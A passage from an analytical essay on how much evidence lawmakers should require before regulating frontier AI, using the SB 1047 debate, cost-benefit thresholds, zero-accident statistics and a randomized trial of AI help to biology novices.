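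Wiener replied that the federal standards institute, NIST, had already published detailed draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, and that the largest developers had promised at the White House and in Seoul to do this kind of testing. The bill referred to outside guidance so that its requirements could change with the science. He wrote that legislators would never legislate if they insisted on waiting until standards were "completely clear". Lessig added that the bill only told developers to "consider" the guidance, whereas Lofgren had described a duty to follow it.

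Wiener was answering a stronger demand than Lofgren had made, since she had not asked for complete clarity. But she didn't say how good the tests would have to be, who should develop them, or by when. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study". New models keep gaining abilities that older tests were not designed to measure, so a legislature that waits for settled tests could wait a very long time.

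If no test can confirm that a model is dangerous, no test can confirm that it is safe either. A state that must prove danger will then fail, as will a developer that must prove safety. Poor tests are therefore not a reason to put the burden of proof on either side. Lofgren assumed that developers should get the benefit of the doubt.

### Marginal risk

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published the most careful of these calls for evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They recommended studying marginal risk across many areas, from scams to biological weapons.

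They thought that much more powerful and risky models were likely to appear "in the near future", and did not recommend waiting. They wanted early-warning systems "as soon as possible", including laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities and reports of misuse. They also favoured transparency requirements for advanced models and suggested that a public registry might help. They hoped that researchers would eventually agree on which policy should follow from which evidence.

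The seventeen academics did not define "highly committal". The term surely covers a ban on training large models but not a registry, and SB 1047 had provisions of both kinds. Its published protocols and audit reports look much like the transparency the academics wanted, while its rule against releasing models with an unreasonable risk was a real commitment. They mentioned the bill only as an example of how little agreement there was, so its supporters and opponents could both quote them. Ion Stoica, one of the seventeen, had also signed at the top of the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto the bill.

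In December, Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, took up the academics' idea in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argued that the United States should depart from its existing rules only once it understood the marginal risks of AI, and cited "a highly respected collection of organized experts" in support. But he changed the academics' proposal in two ways.

Casado defined marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". The academics had used the term to mean any additional risk. If a model doubled the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen, that would be a large marginal risk by the academics' definition, but it might not count by Casado's, because bioterrorism is an old class of risk and laws against it already exist.

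Casado also turned a research priority into a precondition. The academics wanted transparency requirements because these would help people find out what the risks were. But a new transparency requirement departs from the existing rules, so on a literal reading Casado would allow it only after the research it was meant to support. He did not say who would have to do that research or by when.

Casado offered evidence of his own. He wrote that many people in 2019 thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People had also feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, and he had not seen one meaningful example. These are fair examples of false alarms, but they concern existing models, and SB 1047 was written for future ones. He then called AI "tremendously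 safe", citing self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, which are benefits of quite different systems. He had also just written that marginal risk was still a matter of "research questions and hypotheticals", and if so, it was too early to call AI safe.

SB 1047 already included a marginal-risk test that each developer would have had to apply to its own model. Casado wanted somebody to settle the question of marginal risk for AI in general before any such law existed.

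### A forecast grounded in data

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) rejected the demand for demonstrated harm. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he supported safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". But he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom did not explain what this analysis would be. The most natural reading is that somebody should measure what successive models can do and project the trend. Supporters of a bill could do this before anything terrible happened, so it is a much more reasonable demand than NetChoice's. But in the same message he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and his own signing of bills on "specific, known risks", so a legislator who wanted to try again would not have known whether a good forecast would be enough.

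In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd". To support this, he cited the eminence of the people who had helped write it but did not offer a trajectory analysis.

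Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too poor to justify a law. Car insurers can estimate risks by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38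 percent.

A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent, so she would give a one-in-a-million disaster the same probability as a one-in-a-hundred disaster. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, and their scores hardly differ. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another, where ε is the lowest probability she will give. With a minimum of 1 percent, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

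This is a strong argument against basing laws on somebody's probability of extinction. But it doesn't show that the probability is low, and a reader commented under the essay that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to part of this in a note, writing that the "burden of evidence" is "asymmetric" because one side is asking governments to restrict people's freedom. They argued that a liberal state should not do so based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. However, they also claimed that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and left the argument for a later essay. That claim concerns the same probability, so it needs the same kind of support.

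The essay is also less relevant to SB 1047 than its title suggests. The bill covered disasters that cause $500 million of damage, far short of extinction, and forecasters can study earlier cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests or economic effects. The trajectory analysis Newsom apparently wanted would consist largely of such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

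### Whether the remedy would work

After the veto, Lofgren said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose". Being fit for purpose is a separate demand, because someone can be certain that AI will help terrorists and still think that a particular bill would not stop them.

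Lofgren and Eshoo thought the best way to prevent AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons was to control the physical tools needed to make them. They also expected the bill to achieve little because developers could publish open-source models in another state and Californians could download them. Newsom worried about a "false sense of security", since small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

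Controls on laboratory equipment are a good idea, but they don't help against a cyberattack. The point about other states depends on who would publish the models. Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were, which would include most of the large developers. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to cover them as well as the large ones.

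Lofgren's best evidence concerned open-source models. In July 2024, a federal agency reviewed the risks of openly available models and recommended that the government monitor them but not restrict access for the time being. Lessig answered that SB 1047 did not restrict access. This is true of the bill's text, but a developer worried about liability might still keep its model closed.

The developers' acknowledgement of the risks is irrelevant here, but Wiener also pointed out that SB 1047 required the safety tests they had already promised to do. A company that thinks its tests are worth promising can hardly argue that they are useless once they become compulsory, though it can still object to the fines and paperwork.

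Legislators reasonably ask of every bill whether it would work, but nobody can prove that an untried kind of law would. In 2024, supporters could have offered at most a plausible mechanism and experience from other industries.

### The opponents' own predictions

Opponents also made predictions, and we can ask what evidence they had. The NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital investors, warned of "severe unintended consequences". Eight Californian members of Congress wrote that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy", GovTech reported. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a campaign website launched by a16z claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". In a note added to the open letter, Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, called the harms the bill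 addressed "theoretical" but said the damage to American innovation "would be all too real".

The most specific prediction was that companies would leave California, and a16z offered several facts to support it. In 2023 California ranked ninth among the states by number of new technology businesses. San Francisco and San Jose had recently lost technology jobs. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple was building a large campus in North Carolina.

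These facts would fail a marginal-risk test. The companies all moved in 2020 and 2021, years before Wiener introduced SB 1047. California was evidently losing some companies without the bill, but we can't tell from these moves how many more it would have lost with the bill.

Both a16z and Lofgren also cited Europe, where Meta had decided not to release some of its models. Lofgren thought this made the danger of companies leaving "not entirely speculative". Meta's decision shows that regulation can keep a product off a market, but Meta did not move its offices, and the European rules were different. Apple was a weaker example still, since the article a16z cited was about features that Apple "may delay" because of a law on large technology companies.

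The founder of Nous Research, an AI start-up, wrote under the open letter that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. This direct evidence is the closest thing to a demonstrated harm, but it concerns only one company, whose founder was campaigning for a veto at the time.

a16z thought it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. It based this forecast on the growth in computing power used in training, which was increasing about fourfold a year. Sixteen months earlier, no AI model had exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, and now at least three had. This trajectory analysis is respectable for computing power, but Google, Meta and OpenAI had built the three models. a16z also argued that start-ups would pass the $100 million cost threshold because several had raised more than that from investors,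 but this does not mean that they would spend it all on training one model.

Wiener's reply was not much better supported. He wrote that people had made the same predictions about California's privacy law and that these had "consistently proven false", but cited no study. California's continued lead in technology doesn't rule out that some companies left or that the industry would have grown faster without the law. His better argument was that a company could not avoid the bill by moving its offices if it still did business in California. a16z disagreed because it found nothing in the text that tied the duties to doing business in the state.

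So opponents had some evidence, but it was weaker than what they asked of the bill's supporters, who could cite expert testing and warnings from the developers. By Lofgren's own distinction, an exodus of AI companies was also a hypothetical risk. Casado at least acknowledged his bias. Fortune (2024) reported that he told a conference "clearly I've got a bias" as an investor and said he should not drive the debate, although he had been driving the debate over SB 1047.

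None of this makes the demands wrong, since people can apply a good standard unfairly. Narayanan and Kapoor also gave a reason for asking for more evidence from people who want restrictions than from people who oppose them. Someone who accepts it can hold Wiener to a higher standard than a16z, but still shouldn't treat a16z's predictions as established.

### What Brooks and Ng said before 2016

Well-known AI researchers were dismissing fears about AI a decade before SB 1047. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, advised people worried about malevolent AI to "relax. Chill", in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) quotes Brooks as calling it "a mistake" to worry about such AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", mainly because he thought people were confusing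 recent progress in one part of the field with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence".

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, took a similar view in a February 2015 interview. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not see "any realistic path" from current work to the outcomes people feared. In a longer extract in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he compared preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem "hundreds of years from now". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made the same comparison at a conference a year later.

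By August 2024 Ng was running an AI investment fund and opposing SB 1047. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he objected that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology" instead of "concrete risks of actual applications".

In both periods the sceptics wanted people to deal with present problems and leave speculative ones for later. But in 2014 and 2015 Brooks and Ng forecast that the danger was centuries away and explained why, so they had a claim of their own to defend and could turn out to be wrong. Lofgren, Newsom and Casado gave no dates and said only that nobody had shown the danger to be close, which is much easier to defend. Ng himself went from saying the danger was "hundreds of years" away to calling it "hypothetical".

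The feared event had also changed. Brooks and Ng were talking about machines that turn against people, and Ng's point was about how researchers should spend their time. SB 1047 was mostly about people who use models to do harm, and the question was what a state could require of companies. A trial showing that a chatbot helps novices make a pathogen would not have refuted Brooks, because a chatbot could give that help without having any intentions of its own. But it would have partly met the demand for evidence of marginal risk. The calls of 2024 therefore did more than restate the old scepticism, although Ng's own came close to only restating it.

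### Which label fits each text

Whether a call for evidence shifts the burden of proof depends on the baseline, and the fairest one is the ordinary process of making a law. People who want a new law have to persuade a majority of legislators and usually the governor, and if they fail, the existing law stays in force. None of the five main texts changed that. All five reformulated the burden by changing what a law's supporters had to show, or how well they had to show it.

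| Text | What supporters had to show | To what standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Demonstrable risks, adequate tests and a remedy that works | A "sound evidentiary basis" |
| Newsom | That the law reflects where AI capabilities are heading | Not stated |
| Casado | The marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems | A "reasonable understanding" |
| Bommasani and colleagues | The risks that the policy addresses | High for "highly committal" policy, not stated for the rest |
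| Narayanan and Kapoor | That any estimate of extinction risk behind the law has a sound basis | Good enough to convince a reasonable sceptic |

Lofgren's letter opposed a proposed shift in the burden of proof, which did not itself shift the burden. The letter looks like a shift when compared with the bill. The draft she was responding to required developers to give reasonable assurance about their models, and she wanted to remove that duty, which would have left injured people to prove carelessness afterwards.

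I would call Newsom's objection that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" a reformulation, because a legislator could take him at his word and come back with the analysis. The best alternative is to call it a restatement. He set no standard that Wiener could have tried to meet, and he already agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, so the phrase may have been just a more scientific way of saying that the bill had not convinced him.

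The argument that Casado's essay proposed shifting the burden of proof is based on what courts require. Under *Beach*, whoever challenges an economic law bears the burden. Casado wanted the government to establish the marginal risk before making any new rules. If a court enforced that, the burden would move from the challengers to the state. As advice to legislators, it only raises the standard they set for themselves.

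Narayanan and Kapoor were the most open about the burden of proof. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, nobody has this burden, because officials multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the option with the best total. An "asymmetric" burden of evidence departs from this method by letting doubt about the probability count against restrictions. But legislatures rarely decide by cost-benefit analysis, and supporters of a new law usually have to make the case for it anyway.

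Bommasani and colleagues come closest to merely restating a principle hardly anyone would deny, that a drastic policy needs better evidence than a mild one. Sunstein had proposed much the same for environmental law two decades earlier. Bommasani and colleagues add that transparency rules can go ahead on weaker evidence than stricter rules, but they do not say how strong the evidence for stricter rules should be.

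## How much evidence to require before acting

The strength of evidence needed to justify a rule depends on how bad the possible mistakes are. A legislature can pass an unnecessary rule that burdens people without benefit, or reject a rule that would have prevented a disaster. Criminal courts require more proof than civil courts because imprisoning an innocent person is a worse mistake than making the wrong party pay damages. Legislators can reason the same way, and sometimes they can quantify the harm from both mistakes.

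### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose that a rule costs society C dollars a year. Without it, there is a probability p each year of a disaster that does H dollars of damage. The rule cuts that probability by a fraction r, so if r is 0.3, it prevents three disasters in ten. On average, the rule then prevents p × r × H dollars of damage a year. It pays for itself if this is more than C, which means that

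p > C/(rH)

The table applies the formula to an imaginary rule that costs $100 million a year and prevents 30 percent of disasters.

| Damage from one disaster | The rule pays if the yearly probability is above |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 67% |
| $10 billion | 3.3% |
| $1 trillion | 0.033% |

A rule against a disaster that does $500 million in damage, the minimum for a cyberattack to count under SB 1047, is worth its cost only if such a disaster is more likely than not each year. For a $10 billion disaster, a one-in-thirty chance each year is enough. Supporters of a rule that guards against several kinds of disaster can justify it with a lower probability of each, because the benefits add up.

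The rule's effectiveness and cost matter as much as the probability of disaster. If the rule would prevent only 10 percent of disasters, the threshold for the $10 billion disaster rises from 3.3 to 10 percent, and for the $500 million disaster no probability is high enough. Lofgren was therefore right to ask both whether the risk was real and whether SB 1047 would work. If the rule instead drove companies away and cost $1 billion a year, the threshold for the $10 billion disaster would be 33 percent. A legislator can go as badly wrong by accepting an unsupported forecast of an exodus as by accepting an unsupported forecast of catastrophe.

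Courtroom standards of proof can mislead a legislature. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI models are dangerous. She believes that dangerous models would create a 10 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster each year, and that otherwise the models are harmless. That makes her overall estimate of the probability of a disaster 4 percent a year, which is above the threshold, so she should vote for the rule. But if she had to find it more likely than not that the models are dangerous, as OSHA had to for the risk from benzene, she would vote against it.

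The formula treats a $10 billion loss as twenty times as bad as a $500 million loss, although most people would pay extra to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance. It also requires somebody to put a price on deaths. It ignores who loses and who benefits, and someone who thinks a company has a right to publish its work may not accept a restriction just because the total is positive.

### What waiting is worth

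Even a rule that passes this test may be worth postponing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. The owner can still build later if he waits, but he cannot restore the wilderness after building. If he expects to learn more, he should therefore count an extra benefit of waiting. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

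Both sides of the debate over an AI law can use this argument, opponents because laws are hard to repeal and supporters because some harms are hard to undo. Based on the senator's numbers, a lot depends on which of these is true.

If the models are dangerous, the rule prevents $300 million of damage a year on average and costs $100 million, for a net gain of $200 million. If they are harmless, the rule wastes $100 million a year. With a 40 percent chance of danger, the average gain is $20 million a year. Now suppose researchers can find out within a year, at negligible cost, whether the models are dangerous. The table compares her options over ten years with never having a rule.

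| What the legislature does | Average gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Passes a permanent rule now | $200 million |
| Waits a year, then passes the rule only if the models are dangerous | $720 million |
| Passes the rule now and repeals it after a year if the models are harmless | $740 million |

If nobody can repeal the rule, waiting is better by $520 million, because it avoids a 60 percent chance of paying for a useless rule for a decade. If the legislature can repeal the rule, acting now is slightly better, because the research continues either way and the rule gives some protection in the meantime. So the need for more research is not by itself a reason to delay a rule.

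Next, suppose that the rule works only if it takes effect before developers publish their models, which they will do during the year of waiting. Adopting the rule after that year would do no good, so waiting would gain nothing. Even the permanent rule would be better than waiting, by $200 million.

METR (2026), which tests AI models, makes a similar distinction for companies that release a model before a long study of its risks is complete. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if it learns of problems, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This doesn't work if the company cannot withdraw the model, for example because people have downloaded it.

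The effects of regulation can be irreversible too. The OECD's example is equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, whose owners cannot get their money back if the policy changes. Similarly, if a rule requiring AI audits were repealed, companies could not recover what they had spent on them. Auditors might lobby to keep the rule because it gives them work, and repealing it would not create the start-ups that it had deterred people from founding. Legislators can limit this problem by giving the rule an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win another vote to keep it.

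Lofgren needed more than uncertainty to justify setting SB 1047 aside for further study. Someone also had to be doing a study that could settle the matter, the law had to be hard to undo, and any harm during the delay had to be tolerable.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

All of this requires an estimate of p. The subtitle of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* refers to speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification", and the phrase could fairly describe the senator's 40 percent. Data on existing technology do not solve this problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal pointed out that the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but people are worried about future systems rather than today's.

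However, a legislator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, and a rough estimate is sometimes enough. If every reasonable estimate of the probability of a $10 billion disaster were between 5 and 50 percent, experts would disagree by a factor of ten, but the hypothetical rule would still be worth its cost.

Real estimates of risk are often less helpful. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Respondents estimated the risk that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and another quarter were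 at or above 1 percent.

For a $1 trillion disaster, the hypothetical rule is worth its cost if the risk from AI is above 0.033 percent. The median forecast of the total risk is nine times that, so the rule would be worth its cost if AI accounted for more than a ninth of the risk. For a forecaster who put the total risk at 0.005 percent, the rule would not be worth its cost even if AI accounted for all of the risk. These forecasters disagree about whether to have the rule, and the formula cannot resolve that.

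If nobody can estimate the probability of harm well enough to compare it with the threshold for acting, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. A senator who votes against a rule because its supporters have not proved the risk votes as she would if the probability were known to be below the threshold, and voting for it because its opponents have not proved safety likewise treats the probability as above the threshold. The lack of a reliable estimate gives her no reason to put the burden on one side rather than the other.

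So anyone who relies on a default has to defend it on other grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor's appeal to liberty is a good argument against banning research, but a weak one against requiring a large company to publish its test results, because that requirement restricts very little.

Another approach is to choose the default whose worst mistake is smaller. If an unnecessary rule wastes $100 million a year and a missing one could cost billions, this approach favours the rule. But it would also justify spending $100 million a year on defences against an alien invasion, because an invasion would be worse still. Narayanan and Kapoor used aliens as an example of a risk that governments rightly don't worry much about. People who want precaution as the default therefore need some evidence that the danger is real. Researchers can measure what AI models do and how fast they improve, and developers have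 warned about their own products, but nobody has comparable evidence about aliens.

How easily a legislature can correct a mistake is probably the best guide to how much evidence it should require. A legislature loses little by wrongly passing an inexpensive rule that expires in three years, but supporters of an expensive rule that will last for decades should have to provide more evidence. By the same test, a company that can withdraw a model after releasing it has a better claim to the benefit of the doubt than one that cannot.

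### What a quiet record proves

The lack of AI catastrophes that NetChoice cited is evidence, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much it proves.

Suppose an accident happens with probability p on each of n independent occasions. The probability of no accidents is then (1 − p)^n. If no accidents occur, statisticians reject any value of p that gave this outcome a probability below 5 percent. The highest remaining value is the 95 percent upper bound on p, which solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 occasions without an accident, the upper bound on p is about 1 percent.

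The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the next launch, in January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart and all seven people aboard died. After 24 flights without a loss, the upper bound on the failure rate, meaning the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, is about 12 percent. Someone who knew only that record could not have ruled out a failure rate of one in nine. The true rate was probably much lower, since the shuttles lost two crews in 135 missions.

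The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same each time. *Challenger* took off in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed, so the 24 warmer flights were a poor guide. Engineers had also found damage to these seals after some of those flights, which a count of lost crews leaves out.

Suppose that capable chatbots had been widely available for two years when NetChoice wrote its letter. Two years without a catastrophe put the upper bound on its yearly probability at 78 percent. That rules out a probability of 90 percent, but not 50 percent, let alone 4 percent. Showing in this way that the probability is below 3.3 percent, the threshold for the $10 billion disaster, would take about 90 years without a catastrophe. For the $1 trillion disaster, it would take about 9,000 years.

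Setting n to the billions of conversations people had held with AI models by then doesn't change the result. If people hold a billion conversations a year, two years without a catastrophe put the upper bound at 1.5 catastrophes per billion conversations. The next year's billion conversations could then produce 1.5 catastrophes on average, which again means a 78 percent chance of at least one. The models also changed during those two years, so the conversations were no more alike than the shuttle flights.

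The false alarm about GPT-2 that Casado cited is also weak evidence about a model with abilities that earlier ones lacked. To learn about rare disasters caused by new models, researchers have to study something more common that would make a disaster more likely, such as whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people from the Boston area into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models came from OpenAI,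 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the filters that block dangerous biology questions were switched off.

The participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and the participants had to pick their supplies from a list that included unneeded items. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

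Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). AI did not help on this measure, but nine successes are too few to tell much. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. However, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals for the assembly task. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

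Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 percent. This analysis deserves some caution because they had not planned it and chose among several models after seeing the data.

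The interval includes both 1, which would mean that AI makes no difference, and 2, which would mean that AI doubles a novice's chance of success. Suppose one legislature will act only if somebody proves with 95 percent confidence that AI helps novices, while another requires developers to prove with the same confidence that their models do not double novices' success.

| | Supporters of a rule carry the burden | Developers carry the burden |
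|---|---|---|
| What must they show? | AI helps novices | AI does not double novices' success |
| What must the interval exclude? | 1 | 2 and above |
| Does it? | No | No |
| What happens by default? | No new safeguards | Safeguards stay in place |

With the same trial before them, the two legislatures do opposite things.

The standard of proof also matters. If each claim only had to be more likely than not, supporters could show that AI helps, since the probability of that is 85.5 percent. Developers could show that AI does not double success, since a rough calculation from the interval puts the chance of a doubling at about 13 percent. Both sides would meet this standard because AI can raise success a little without doubling it.

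Hong and colleagues wrote that the models "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex procedures. This accurately describes the 153 participants, but it doesn't show that AI cannot substantially help novices. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 19 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

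They also warned against treating the results as a worst case. The participants did not have to find or equip a laboratory, which made the tasks easier than a real attack. But 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, noted that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the models in the trial were no longer the best.

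The trial still changed forecasters' estimates. Parry and colleagues reported that the median forecaster had expected 12 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists' median guesses were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7 percent. Updating in this way is right under the threshold formula, because the evidence changes the probability even if it is not statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level.

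A larger trial could give stronger evidence. If AI makes no difference and about 6.6 percent of people succeed with or without it, researchers would need roughly 450 participants to have an even chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. The trial with 153 people cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and most of that was fixed. Even if a trial of 450 cost three times as much, it would cost less than 6 percent of what the imaginary rule costs in a year.

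### Choosing what to presume

The null hypothesis is the claim that statisticians keep until the data contradict it. In the trial, the null hypothesis was that AI does not help. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compared the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. An auditor can presume that an AI system complies with a rule and look for evidence that it does not, or presume that it does not comply and look for evidence that it does. The data and the mathematics may be the same, but if the data are poor, the system passes under the first presumption and fails under the second.

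Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on hiring software. They say the law requires "statistically significant" bias audits but does not specify the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes that the software is fair, this requirement makes little sense, because data can contradict a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. A fair employer could collect data for years and never get a significant result.

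The presumption also affects what companies disclose. If an auditor presumes that the software is fair, an employer has good reason to hand over as little data as possible, because limited data cannot overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes bias, the employer needs good data to rebut that presumption.

Whoever chooses the null hypothesis also has to decide how often the test may wrongly reject it. Researchers usually allow 5 percent, as Hong and colleagues did, but this convention ignores how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Their trial had at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and about a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling of the odds. That may suit a scientist who doesn't want to publish a false discovery. A legislator worried about biological weapons should probably want a miss to be less likely than a false alarm, because missing a real danger could do far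 more harm.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out an error rate from the stakes instead. In their model, a company pays a fee to enter a market and receives a licence to earn up to a capped amount, depending on how its system performs in tests. The regulator presumes that the system does not comply. If a non-compliant system passes with probability α, the company can expect to earn at most α times the cap. It can expect no profit from entering if this is no more than the fee, so the regulator sets α to the fee divided by the cap. In one experiment the fee was 15 and the cap 250, which gives an α of 6 percent. A compliant system passes more often than that, so its developer expects to make a profit and enters.

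This has the same form as C/(rH), the cost of a decision divided by what is at stake. The more a company can earn from a bad system, the harder the test has to be. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 2,500, the test could let a bad system pass at most 0.6 percent of the time.

Singh and colleagues also proved that no such scheme can work perfectly for some rules, because companies can mix bad systems. Suppose a rule requires 70 percent accuracy for both men and women. One system is right 95 percent of the time for men and 60 percent for women, and another has the opposite scores. Both break the rule. But a company that picks one of them at random for each user is right 77.5 percent of the time for both men and women, so it complies without improving either system. To keep every bad system out and let every good one in, the regulator needs a rule under which any mixture of failing systems also fails.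 A checklist that requires a company to pass every item usually does not meet this condition. The regulator can ban the mixtures too, but will then turn away some companies that comply.

The scheme depends on companies responding to expected profit and on regulators being able to repeat tests many times. These assumptions are reasonable for accuracy or bias in hiring software. They are less reasonable for biological weapons, where a trial takes months and a company's possible earnings have no clear relation to the damage its model could do. There, a legislature should base the acceptable error rates on the potential harm. If it requires evidence by law, it needs to specify the presumption, the size of effect that matters, and how often the test may be wrong in each direction. If the law requires only "significant" evidence of uplift, whoever designs the trial will make those choices.

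## Who has to produce the evidence

Developers usually run the tests on AI models. The trial with 153 novices needed models with their biology filters switched off, which only the companies running those models could arrange. Developers also know what data went into a model, what their own staff found when they tested it, and what customers do with it. They publish only some of this. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise California on AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), cites an index that scores 14 major developers on their openness. In 2024 the average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for the effects of models after release. Outside researchers cannot easily fill the gaps, because many companies' terms of service forbid the kind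 of testing that would reveal dangers.

Suppose the state has to prove a model dangerous and nobody has to produce evidence. A developer that suspects its new model could help beginners make a pathogen then has a reason not to test it. A test may create the evidence the state needs, and without that evidence the state has no case and the model stays on the market. A responsible company may test anyway, but it then takes a risk that rivals avoid by not testing. A duty to produce evidence removes this incentive not to test, even if the state still has to convince a court.

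### No data, no market

For about forty years, US chemicals law gave companies an incentive not to study the risks of their chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. The agency therefore often needed test results before it could require testing. In the law's first three decades, the EPA required tests on only about 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals in use when it began its reviews.

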